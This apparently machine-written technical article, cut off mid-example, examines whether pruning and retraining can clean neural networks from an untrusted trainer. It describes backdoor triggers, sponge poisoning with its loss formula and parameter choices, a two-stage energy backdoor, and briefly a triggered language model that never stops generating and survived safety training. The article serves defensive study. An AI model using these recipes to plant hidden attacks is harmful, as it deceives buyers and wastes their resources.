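# Pruning and compression as a way to clean models trained by an untrusted party

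## Outsourced training, hidden attacks and clean-up after delivery

Pruning shrinks a trained neural network by deleting some of its weights or neurons. Engineers use it to fit models onto phones, sensors and other devices with little memory or battery. Security researchers also use it for sanitisation, which means changing a finished model to remove or weaken an attack that an untrusted party may have hidden in it. Pruning suits this purpose because buyers can do it after delivery, without any control over training, and many would compress the model anyway. Whether pruning removes the attack, and how much accuracy the model loses, depends heavily on how the attacker built the attack.

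Training a large network takes more computing power than most firms own, so many hand the job to a contractor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a version of this arrangement that later work adopted. The buyer sends the contractor a training dataset and a description of the network, including the number of layers, their size and the functions they use. The contractor sends back the trained parameters. The buyer does not fully trust the contractor, so she keeps back some labelled examples as a validation set. She deploys the model if its accuracy on those examples reaches a target, which might come from a service contract, her knowledge of the task, or a simpler model that she trained in-house.

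A dishonest contractor can slip doctored examples into the training data, alter the training procedure, or set the weights by hand. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, set the weights by hand and argue that this gives an attacker more freedom than doctoring the data does. An attacker can also tamper with a model that someone else trained. In *The SkipSponge attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2025) added an energy-wasting attack to a finished model using only a few data samples.

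Buyers who download a ready-made model and adapt it face much the same risk. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted an attack in a network for American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. The retraining did not remove the attack. The adapted network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs carrying the attacker's pattern. A network without the attack, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

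### Neurons and zeros

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. It passes the total through an activation function. The most common one in image networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces any negative total with zero and leaves a positive total alone:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

For a neuron with inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1.5, and a bias of 0.2, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the neuron outputs zero. If the second input drops to 0, the total and the output are both 1.2. Training fixes the weights and biases, but the inputs change with every image, so a neuron can be dormant (zero output) for one image and active for the next.

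Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs that are zero for a given input. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are zero whatever the input, and much of the argument about pruning as a defence depends on this difference. Activation sparsity also depends on the design of the network. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that ReLU remains dominant in image networks largely because it produces so many zeros, while modern language models tend to use smoother functions that shrink small values without zeroing them.

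### Two kinds of harm that an accuracy check misses

The US standards body NIST (2025) distinguishes integrity attacks, which make a system produce the predictions an attacker wants, from availability attacks, which disrupt timely and reliable access to it.

A backdoor is an attack on integrity. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker. One trigger in *BadNets* was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. On handwritten digits, their error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's, and in some runs slightly lower. The model passes the buyer's validation because the validation set contains no triggers.

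An attack on availability can leave every answer correct but make the model use more energy to produce it. Some specialised chips save energy by zero-skipping, which means omitting any multiplication in which one factor is zero. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, trained networks to keep more neurons active on every input, which leaves such a chip with little to skip. They used a chip simulator to measure the ratio of energy used with zero-skipping to energy used without it. For VGG16, a large image network, trained on photographs of faces, the ratio rose from 0.627 to 0.965, so zero-skipping saved almost no energy. Accuracy also rose, from 77.1% to 80.2%, so a buyer choosing between the two models on accuracy would have picked the attacked one.

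The harm depends on the hardware. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, so they have no such saving to lose. The survey also notes that input filters do not help against an attack stored in the weights, because the inputs look normal.

To detect the attack by measuring energy as well as accuracy, the buyer would need to know how much energy an honest model should use. In the experiments by Cinà and colleagues, clean models had energy ratios from 0.627 to 0.767, depending on the network and the dataset. A limit of 0.77 would accept all of them, but it would also let an attacker raise the energy use of that face-recognition VGG16 by more than a fifth. An attacker who knows the limit can adjust the attack's strength to stay under it.

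### What the buyer has to work with

Once the model arrives, the buyer has its weights and can change them. She also has some clean data, at least the validation set. If she supplied the training data, she has that too, but someone who downloaded a model may have only a small sample. The buyer can run the model and perhaps train it briefly. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports that brief further training of AlexNet, an older image network, finished within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. The paper's form of pruning takes even less computation, because it requires only running the model on validation inputs.

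The client has no trustworthy record of the training, and she does not know whether the model has a trigger or, if it does, what the trigger is. She also has no clean version of the same model to compare it with, and training one herself would mean doing the job she paid someone else to do.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and quantisation

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero. Neuron pruning removes whole neurons and all their connections or, in image networks, whole channels (groups of neurons that share one set of weights) and all their connections. Engineers usually call weight pruning unstructured, because the zeros are scattered, and neuron pruning structured, but Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) classify both as unstructured in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*.

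The buyer's savings depend on whether pruning removes whole neurons or sets individual weights to zero. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), removing neurons leaves a smaller network that runs on standard hardware, while zeroing individual weights usually preserves accuracy better but speeds up the network only when very many weights are zero and the system can exploit them.

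The simplest way to choose weights is by magnitude, on the assumption, as *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) puts it, that small weights have a negligible effect on the prediction. (Methods for language models often use more elaborate scores.) Suppose one neuron has a bias of zero and these six weights:

0.8, −0.05, 0.3, 0.02, −0.6, 0.04

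To prune half of them, ignore the signs, find the three smallest and set them to zero:

0.8, 0, 0.3, 0, −0.6, 0

If every input equals 1, pruning barely changes the neuron's output, from 0.51 to 0.50. If the fourth input is 50 and the others stay at 1, pruning lowers the output from 1.49 to 0.50, because it removes a tiny weight that multiplied a large input. Magnitude alone is therefore not enough to identify the weights an attack depends on.

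After pruning, half of the neuron's weights in the example are zero, but the neuron is still active. Pruning has therefore increased weight sparsity without changing activation sparsity, which is what the energy attack reduces. A chip that skips zero weights would save energy on the pruned neuron, but one that skips only zero activations would not.

A single pruning threshold often applies to the whole network, as in *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026), so one neuron may lose most of its weights while another loses almost none.

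Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually brief and on a small clean dataset. It starts from the delivered weights and changes them in small steps. Pruning followed by fine-tuning is called fine-pruning. The fine-tuning can recover accuracy lost in pruning and overwrite whatever remains of the attack.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a smaller set of values. An 8-bit format allows at most 256 values. If the values are spaced 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.83 becomes 0.8 and one of 0.04 becomes 0. Like pruning, quantisation alters the weights slightly, and an attacker who expects this can plan for it.

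### Measuring a clean-up

Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without a trigger, is an average, so it can hide large losses in individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired 100-class image classifier in which the backdoor worked on only 0.05% of inputs and average clean accuracy had risen by 0.72 percentage points. However, in each of three repetitions, accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points, which makes the repair a failure for a buyer who cares about that class.

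Attack success rate is the share of test inputs that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. When the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, this is the share of triggered inputs that receive it. When any wrong answer will do, Liu and colleagues compute it as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones. An honest model can score above zero on that formula. In *BadNets*, putting the yellow square on the signs lowered an honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, which gives an attack success rate of about 9%. A repair that brought a backdoored network down to 9% on that test would therefore match the honest network.

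For energy attacks, the energy ratio defined above has a maximum of 1, at which point zero-skipping saves nothing. The ratio compares a model with itself, so it can miss other savings. For example, deleting half the neurons might halve energy use but leave the ratio unchanged. The energy increase compares the attacked model with a cleanly trained one. Cinà and colleagues report it as a quotient, so their figure of 1.13 means 13% more energy.

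The last measure is the excess removed, the share of the attack's extra cost that a defence eliminates. Write A and C for the energy use of the attacked and the clean model before the defence, and A′ and C′ for their energy use after it:

excess removed = 1 − (A′ − C′) / (A − C)

The most important term is C′, the clean model after the same treatment. Pruning reduces the energy use of almost any model, attacked or not, so a fall in the attacked model's energy use is not in itself evidence that the attack is gone. The following invented numbers show how large the mistake could be.

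| Invented energy units | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 100 | 75 |
| Attacked model | 140 | 105 |
| Gap | 40 | 30 |

Someone who compares the pruned attacked model (105 units) with the original clean model (100) will conclude that pruning removed 35 of the 40 extra units, or 88% of the excess. Compared with the pruned clean model (75), the attacked model still uses 30 extra units, so pruning removed only 25% of the excess. Even that figure overstates the benefit, because pruning cut both models' use by a quarter and the attacked model still uses 40% more than the clean one. If pruning had reduced the attacked model to 80 units, the gap would have been 5 and the 88% figure would have been correct.

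Hasan and colleagues tested a clean model, an attacked model and a pruned version of each. Pruning reduced energy use and delay in both the clean and the attacked model. Gu, Gao and colleagues ask for similar care across the field, because an increase in resource use means little unless the benign reference uses the same model, hardware and batch size.

Researchers can build a pruned clean control because they train both models themselves, but the buyer cannot. In the invented example, she would see her energy bill fall from 140 to 105 but could not know that the bill for an honest model would have been 75.

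## Models trained to waste energy, and repair by retraining

Cinà and colleagues first posted their energy attack, sponge poisoning, in March 2022 and published it in a journal in 2025. It grew out of sponge examples, single inputs that an attacker optimises to make a network use as much energy as possible. These take a lot of computing to make, and the attacker has to keep sending them. An attacker who controls the training can instead set the weights so that every ordinary input takes more energy and time to process, with no further effort.

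### What zero-skipping hardware saves

A zero-skipping chip can avoid a lot of work, because each zero output makes many multiplications in the next layer unnecessary. Cinà and colleagues cite measurements by Albericio and colleagues in which, on average, 44% of a network's operations involved a zero. Cnvlutin, the accelerator Albericio's group designed to skip these operations, halved energy use and raised throughput 1.37-fold.

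Sponge poisoning can at most eliminate the energy saved by zero-skipping. The attack doesn't change the network's size, so energy use without zero-skipping stays the same. Energy use with zero-skipping therefore rises by a factor equal to the attacked model's energy ratio divided by the clean model's. VGG16 on photographs of faces has a clean ratio of 0.627, so the attack can increase its energy use by at most 59% (1/0.627 ≈ 1.59). For a network with a clean ratio of 0.767, the maximum increase is 30%.

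### A training loss that counts active neurons

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures only how wrong the predictions are. Sponge poisoning subtracts a second term:

loss = Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

L is the ordinary prediction error for an input x with correct answer y, and w is the weights. E estimates how many neurons are active for x. Because of the minus sign, activating more neurons lowers the loss. The attacker sets λ, the strength of the attack, which must be high enough to noticeably increase energy use but not so high that accuracy suffers.

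The first sum runs over the whole training set, while the second runs only over a subset that the attacker picks. A dishonest contractor could use every example, but Cinà and colleagues limited the subset to 5% or 15% of the training set so that the results would also apply to federated learning. In that setting, many participants train a shared model, and an attacker may control only a few of the updates.

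Counting active neurons exactly would give training nothing to work with. The count jumps from 0 to 1 the moment an output leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, while training works by following slopes. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation, which they add up over all the neurons in the network:

E = Σ φ² / (φ² + σ)

Here φ is a neuron's output and σ is a small positive constant. With σ = 0.0001, an output of 0 adds nothing to the count, 0.01 adds 0.5, 0.1 adds 0.99 and 1 adds 0.9999. A slightly active neuron counts almost as much as one with a large output, and a zero-skipping chip uses just as much energy on it.

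The attacker has to choose σ carefully. If σ is 0.1, an output of 0.1 adds only 0.09, and training can gain more by enlarging outputs that are already positive than by activating more neurons. If σ is tiny, the curve is nearly as abrupt as the exact count. Its slope is 2φσ/(φ² + σ)², which at an output of 0.1 is about 0.2 for σ = 0.0001 but only 0.0000002 for σ = 10⁻¹⁰. The attack weakened at both extremes in the experiments. A hundred validation images were enough to find good values for σ and λ, and using the full test sets gave similar values.

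The earlier work on sponge examples, by Shumailov and colleagues, maximised the ℓ2 norm of the activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. This norm is a poor guide to energy use because the chip can skip neurons whose output is zero. Four neurons with outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a norm of 4, and four with outputs of 1 each have a norm of only 2, yet the chip can skip three of the first group and none of the second. Large activations also conflict with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps weights small, whereas many small activations do not.

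Cinà and colleagues tried the older measure in their own attack, but it raised energy use by at most 0.9%. On VGG16 trained on faces, with the attack applied to 5% of updates, energy use fell by about a quarter and accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 18.9%.

### Results on simulated hardware

The main experiments used two image networks, ResNet18 with about 11 million weights and VGG16 with about 138 million. The three datasets were CIFAR10 (small photographs of objects in 10 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which Cinà and colleagues sorted into 8 classes by make-up, smile and open mouth). Each network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. All energy figures come from a simulator of a zero-skipping chip.

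When the attacker controlled 5% of updates and λ was 1, the attack raised energy use by 12% (ResNet18 on traffic signs) to 54% (VGG16 on faces). With stronger settings, the increase was 22–56%. Controlling 15% of updates made little difference, so knowing that most of the training was honest gives a buyer little reassurance.

The worst case was again VGG16 on faces, where the ratio rose from 0.627 to 0.984. This eliminated 96% of the savings from zero-skipping, while accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7%. On the other two datasets, the stronger settings reduced accuracy by up to 2.4 percentage points. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that accuracy rose on faces because the network used more of its neurons with smaller weights, which could give smoother decisions, but they did not test this.

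The attack mostly increased activity in ReLU layers and in max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch of their input. Convolutions, which compute weighted sums over small patches of an image, rarely output an exact zero even in a clean network, so the attack had little sparsity to remove there. In ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the share of active outputs rose from about 50% to 90% in the first ReLU layer, but by only about 10 percentage points in the last.

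A later replication found far smaller effects. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, ran sponge poisoning on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, and the energy ratio rose from 86.59% to 87.13%, or 0.6% more energy. Their clean network used 87% of the maximum energy, against 75% in the original experiments, so there was less saving for the attack to remove. Even so, it removed only 4% of that saving, compared with more than a third in the original experiments at λ = 1. The largest rise in the replication was about 2 millijoules per image, or 2.4%, for MobileNet-V2 (a small network for phones) on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class image dataset.

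A weaker setting of λ or a different training recipe could explain part of the gap. The replication also left out VGG16 and the face images, where the original effect was largest. Still, a buyer should not assume 56% is the typical damage.

### Repair by flipping the sign

The same formula can undo the attack. The buyer takes the delivered weights and trains further with a plus sign in front of λ:

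loss = Σ L(x, y, w) + λ Σ E(x, w)

Active neurons now raise the loss, so training silences those that the predictions can do without. Cinà and colleagues applied this to their most wasteful models. The excess removed follows from their figures, and because the network's size does not change, energy ratios can stand in for energy. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10:

1 − (0.770 − 0.749) / (0.922 − 0.749) = 0.88

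| Network and images | Ratio: clean | Attacked | Repaired | Excess removed | Accuracy: clean | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 88% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 88% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 55% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 18% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 90.3% |
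| ResNet18, CelebA | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 136% | 76.2% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 120% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The results of repair range from almost no improvement to better than the clean model. ResNet18 on CIFAR10 lost half a percentage point of accuracy and used 3% more energy than the clean model. VGG16 on traffic signs lost almost three points and still used 29% more.

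Figures above 100% mean that the repaired model uses less energy than the honest one. Cinà and colleagues did not run the control these figures call for, which is to put a clean model through the same repair. The repair would presumably have made that model sparser too. If it lowered the clean ResNet18 on CIFAR10 from 0.749 to 0.700 (an invented figure), the excess removed would be 60%, not 88%. The percentages therefore probably overstate how well the repair undoes the attack, although the buyer's energy bill still falls.

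The repair also worked less well where the attack had been stronger. On faces, both attack and repair used λ = 2.5, and the repair removed all of the excess. On CIFAR10, the attack used 2.5 and the repair used 1. On traffic signs, the repair again used 1. It removed 55% of the excess on ResNet18, where the attack had used 5, and 18% on VGG16, where the attack had used 10. The datasets and the values of σ also differ, so this is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, an attacker can make the damage harder to repair by training with a larger λ.

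The buyer cannot respond simply by raising her own λ. Cinà and colleagues found that large values produced models that consumed less energy than normally trained ones but were too inaccurate to use. An energy term that is too strong can leave neurons permanently at zero.

### Does repair cost as much as a new model?

Cinà and colleagues conclude that the buyer should discard the model. They argue that a few epochs of repair leave a model that either uses more energy or is less accurate than a clean one, while a long repair takes as much computation as training from scratch.

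A full-length repair takes slightly more computation than training a new model. The reported repair runs used the same batch size as the original training and lasted the same 100 epochs. The energy term needs an extra pass through the network for 5% of the examples, so each epoch takes roughly 5% more computation. A buyer who can afford this repair could train a new model instead. Training it on her own data would also get rid of anything else the contractor had hidden in the weights, such as a backdoor, which the energy term does not target.

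The repairs in the table may not have needed the full 100 epochs. According to the paper's appendix, they used the settings that reached low energy use and high accuracy "with fewer epochs", but it does not give the number. If 20 epochs were enough, repair would have taken about a fifth as much training as a new model, which would be reasonable for ResNet18 on CIFAR10. The claim that repair takes exactly as much training as a new model is therefore unproven for the paper's best results. In the abstract of the journal version, Cinà and colleagues claim more cautiously that repair poses "prohibitive costs for most users" and that the problem remains open.

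Discarding the face classifiers also looks wrong if the buyer has already repaired them, because both repaired networks were more accurate and used less energy than their clean counterparts. If the buyer's processor does not skip zeros, there is no waste to repair.

The repair used the original training set, which for CIFAR10 means 50,000 labelled images. Someone who downloaded the model may have only a few hundred, and the experiments do not show how well the method works with so little data. She cannot train a replacement either, so discarding the model means finding another supplier. Hasan and colleagues turned to pruning as a less demanding repair that works after training.

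Another possible repair that takes little compute is to treat every small activation as zero. In the smooth count, an output of 0.1 counts almost as much as a large one, and weight decay keeps outputs small, so much of a sponge-poisoned network's extra activity might come from outputs that hardly matter. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe experiments by Krithivasan and colleagues with activation thresholds and with compression, neither of which substantially reduced the waste without hurting accuracy. Those experiments used crafted inputs on unpoisoned models, however, and a poisoned model may respond differently.

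### Sponge poisoning on phones

A simulator cannot show whether a real device loses battery life. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, ran attacked versions of two small networks, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, on Android phones. One phone had a recent Snapdragon 8Gen1 processor and the other an older Snapdragon 845. An app classified CIFAR10 images continuously with the phone in flight mode, the screen at its dimmest and other programs closed.

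On the newer chip, a fixed amount of work with the clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery. The attacked versions used 17%, 20% and 21% with λ set to 1, 10 and 20. For MobileNetV2, battery use rose from 16% to 20%. On the older chip, the increases were two or three percentage points and did not grow steadily with λ, and the typical rate of discharge for MobileNetV2 fell. Wang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about that chip. They suggest that newer processors are more vulnerable because they have better accelerators, so the attack can remove more of their efficiency.

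The phones' logs of current and voltage don't fit this account well. For MobileNetV3 on the newer chip, average power rose from 6.3 to 7.1 watts at λ = 20, but the attacked model also finished about 9% sooner. Multiplying power by time shows that energy use rose by only about 2% at λ = 20 and fell by about 4% at λ = 10. For MobileNetV2, the attacked model used slightly less power on average on both chips.

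The battery percentage and the logs imply different sizes for the effect, so at least one of them is wrong. Heat may have affected the measurements, because the newer phone slowed down to avoid overheating. Wang and colleagues also warn that power figures from Android software can be very inaccurate, because Google has restricted access to more precise ones.

It is also uncertain how much either processor gains from zeros. The zero-skipping phone chip that Wang and colleagues describe is a third processor, Samsung's Exynos 9820. It runs at 2.1 trillion operations per second on a network with no zero weights and at 6.9 trillion when 75% of the weights are zero. However, these speeds show the effect of zeros in the weights, while sponge poisoning targets zeros in the activations.

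### Energy waste behind a trigger

An energy attack is harder to detect by measuring energy use if it is a backdoor that wastes energy only when a trigger appears. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues built such a backdoor for ordinary image networks in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

Training has two stages. In the first, the attacker adds an extra class for images that carry the trigger, so that the network learns to distinguish them from clean images. In this stage, the attacker also trains the network to use more energy on triggered images and less on clean ones, while keeping its classifications correct. In the second stage, the attacker deletes the extra class and fine-tunes the network until it gives triggered images their true labels, so the buyer sees sensible answers with or without the trigger.

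In tests by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues on two networks and two datasets, the backdoored models used only 1.1% to 1.4% more energy on triggered images than on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored ResNet-18 used 50.39 millijoules on a clean image and 50.98 on a triggered one, compared with 50.57 for a network without the backdoor. The backdoored network's accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged, at 94.4%.

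On Tiny ImageNet, the same network lost almost five points of clean accuracy and used more energy than an honestly trained one, even on inputs without the trigger. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset and to the conflict between the two energy goals, which a small network has little capacity to meet together.

Triggers can waste far more energy in models where the amount of computation varies with the input. Gu and colleagues describe a poisoned language model that never ends its answer when the input contains the trigger. The attack worked every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and later safety training did not remove it. Limiting the length of answers would cap the wasted computation. No similar limit can be set for an image network of fixed size, because the attack only restores multiplications that zero-skipping had removed.

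Monitoring activation sparsity would probably work poorly against the image backdoor. This method, which Gu and colleagues list as a defence against sponge examples, flags inputs that activate unusually many neurons. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, energy ratios ranged from 84.6% to 87.9% on clean images and from 86.2% to 88.3% on triggered ones, so any threshold low enough to catch most of the triggered images would also flag many clean ones.

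*Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* leaves defences to future work. Sign-flipped retraining looks poorly suited as a defence, because the buyer has only clean images and the attacker has already trained the network to use little energy on them. Retraining might still deactivate some of the neurons that the trigger activates, but only by chance, and without the trigger the buyer could not measure whether it had.

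## Pruning energy-wasting models for wearable sensors

A fitness band runs its network all day on a small battery, so an attack that wastes energy on every input could do more harm there than on a server. In a study posted in May 2025, Hasan and colleagues therefore tested pruning networks for wearable sensors as an alternative to the retraining that Cinà and colleagues had tried.

### Attacked networks for recognising activities

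Hasan and colleagues used two public datasets, UCI HAR and MotionSense, which contain motion readings from smartphones that volunteers carried while they walked, climbed stairs, sat or stood. They trained small networks to identify the activity, applying the sponge loss, which rewards active neurons, to 0%, 10% or 100% of the training samples. The 0% networks served as clean controls.

They then pruned each network at rates from 10% to 50%, removing either weights or neurons, and recorded its accuracy, energy use and latency (the time it takes to answer). They measured energy use with CodeCarbon, a program that estimates how much electricity a computer uses while running code. They ran the tests on a desktop with a graphics card, not a wearable device.

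Pruning 10% of neurons noticeably reduced energy use and latency and left accuracy about the same. Higher rates reduced energy use and latency further but lowered accuracy. Weight pruning preserved accuracy better than neuron pruning and reduced latency more. Hasan and colleagues concluded that pruning is a robust defence against sponge attacks. They present these results as plots, so the exact savings are hard to state.

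Pruning a given percentage of neurons removes more weights than pruning the same percentage of weights, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* gives the example of a network with two inputs, two layers of five neurons and one output, which has 40 weights. Pruning 20% of the weights removes 8, while pruning 20% of the neurons removes one neuron from each layer of five and 12 weights in total. The effect grows with the pruning rate. Removing half the neurons in two neighbouring layers removes three quarters of the weights between them, so neuron pruning at 50% is much harsher than weight pruning at 50%.

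Gu and colleagues, citing the version of the study published at the GLOBECOM conference, report that pruning cut the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times, with some loss of accuracy. The text of the May preprint contains neither number. If both numbers are multiples of an unpruned clean network's energy use, pruning appears to have removed 1 − (1.3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 90% of the excess. But if the same pruning would have halved the clean network's energy use, the pruned attacked network would still use 2.6 times as much energy as the pruned clean one, and measured against that network, the excess would have fallen by 73%.

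A fourfold increase is also difficult to explain, because sponge poisoning can only cancel what zero-skipping saves. It could quadruple energy use only on a chip where zero-skipping had been saving three quarters of the energy, but in the simulations by Cinà and colleagues, zero-skipping saved at most 37%. On a desktop graphics card, the attack should have had almost no effect.

### Clean networks became cheaper too

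Pruning also reduced the clean networks' energy use, so a repair should be judged by how much of the energy gap between attacked and clean networks remains afterwards. Hasan and colleagues had all the models they needed to measure this, but they don't report a figure.

The original gap in energy use between the clean and attacked networks may have been tiny, as Hasan and colleagues call the differences marginal. The excess removed is measured as a fraction of that gap, so when the gap is small, slight measurement errors can greatly distort the result. Suppose a clean network uses 100 units of energy and an attacked one uses 102, and each reading can be off by 2 units in either direction. The measured gap could then be anything from −2 to 6, and a useless defence could appear to remove the whole excess.

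The attack was in one way easier to notice than on image networks. Accuracy fell when it used 10% of the samples, so a buyer with a strict accuracy target might have rejected the model without measuring its energy use.

### How CodeCarbon arrives at an energy figure

CodeCarbon adds up the energy used by the processor, memory and graphics card, but it does not always measure all three. Hasan and colleagues cite version 2.4.1. According to the older edition of CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the program assumed memory drew 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes, whatever the computer was doing. On Windows, it could measure an Intel processor only if the user had separately installed Intel Power Gadget. Without any measuring tool, it assumed the processor drew half its rated power.

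For a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and a processor rated at 125 watts, these assumptions give 24 + 62.5 = 86.5 watts, however many neurons are active. Excluding the graphics card's share, the energy figure is therefore the running time multiplied by a constant. Hasan and colleagues do not say which method their computer used. If it used this one, their energy and latency results are largely the same measurement in different units.

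The graphics card has its own power sensor, but the current edition of CodeCarbon's *Methodology* warns that the reading covers the whole card, including any work for other programs. By default, CodeCarbon takes a reading every 15 seconds. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that the sensors in Nvidia cards provide new values only about ten times a second, which has forced researchers to lengthen their test runs by several orders of magnitude. A small activity network that answers in a millisecond can process a hundred samples between two updates.

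Short runs can cause large errors in power measurements. In *FinGraV* (2024), the error was about 80% for a matrix multiplication much shorter than the sensor's one-millisecond averaging window, compared with 20% for one that lasted longer than the window. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in sensors of more than 70 Nvidia cards. On two data-centre cards, the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only 25% of the running time.

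Hasan and colleagues plot some energy values as zero, explaining that CodeCarbon could not register such small amounts, especially for heavily pruned networks. This is plausible, since a millisecond at 86.5 watts uses about 0.00000002 kilowatt-hours. But a running network always uses some energy, so the zeros make heavy pruning look better than it is. They occur most often at the pruning rates where the defence appears strongest.

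Longer runs make the estimates more accurate, but not exact. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared CodeCarbon with a meter between a workstation and the wall socket. He ran image classifiers for 2 minutes and language models for 15, and averaged three runs of each. The estimates followed the general pattern of the meter's readings but were consistently too low, with errors of up to 40%.

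An estimate that is too low by a fixed amount would get the difference between two models right but distort their ratio. If two models use 140 and 100 units and the tool misses 30 units each time, its estimates are 110 and 70. An overhead of 40% then looks like 57%.

### Zeroed weights on ordinary processors

Even perfect measurements would probably show no speedup from zeroing a network's weights on a desktop, because the zeros stay in memory and standard matrix routines multiply by them like any other number. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Pruning at initialization does not increase efficiency* suggests checking this by setting every weight in a model to zero and comparing its speed with the original's.

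Software can avoid these multiplications by storing only the remaining weights. But it must also store each weight's position, which takes extra memory, as Tasou and colleagues point out. Looking up the positions also takes time. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes tests on a graphics card in which skipping the zeros was slower than multiplying by them, even in networks with 90% of their weights at zero. On an ordinary processor, a version of the image network AlexNet with 89% zeros was 25% slower than the full one. Hasan and colleagues pruned less than in either of these tests, at most 50%.

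Zeros can save some power without saving time. Electronic circuits use energy when their bits switch, so a graphics card's power draw depends partly on the numbers it multiplies. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports tests in which power depended less on the values than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next. Large blocks of zeros still used power in these tests because the card did not switch anything off while processing them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes experiments by Gregersen and colleagues, who varied the values and the share of zeros in large matrices. Power changed by almost 40%, while the average running time on an A100 stayed the same to within microseconds.

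If zeroed weights were saving energy on the desktop, they would probably lower power without changing speed. Hasan and colleagues instead found shorter running times, and weight pruning shortened them more than neuron pruning did. One would expect neuron pruning to give the larger speedup, because removing neurons makes the matrices smaller.

The unexpected result could have come from start-up overhead, other programs running on the computer, an unusual storage format or the way the researchers pruned neurons. If they set the neurons' weights to zero but left the matrices at full size, neuron pruning would save no time either. Without knowing the cause, a buyer should not expect weight pruning to speed up a network on ordinary hardware.

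### A small layer worked by hand

Some chips skip computations involving zeros, and sponge poisoning can waste substantial energy on these chips by removing zero activations. Weight pruning creates zero weights instead, so whether it repairs the damage depends on which zeros the chip skips.

In this example, a layer takes two inputs, with values 1 and 2, and has four ReLU neurons that feed three neurons in the next layer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the invented attack changes only two biases, though real sponge training also changes the weights.

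| Neuron | Weights | Honest bias | Attacked bias | Honest output | Attacked output | Attacked output after weight pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | −0.7, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.05, −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.1, 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

Without the attack, neurons 3 and 4 output zero. The attack activates both by raising their biases, so activation sparsity falls from 50% to zero.

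Pruning the smallest half of the weights removes the four incoming weights of neurons 3 and 4, so both neurons lose their connection to the input. In the honest layer, both still output zero. In the attacked layer, each outputs its bias, and both outputs are larger than before. Before pruning, some inputs (1 and 5, for example) could still make neuron 3 output zero, but now none can. Weight sparsity has risen from zero to 50%, while activation sparsity is still zero.

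How much computation this takes depends on the chip. The four neurons have 8 incoming weights and 12 outgoing ones, so a chip that skips no multiplications performs 20. The next table lists the number of multiplications on three kinds of chip. In the last two rows, pruning removes neurons 3 and 4 entirely, including their biases and outgoing weights.

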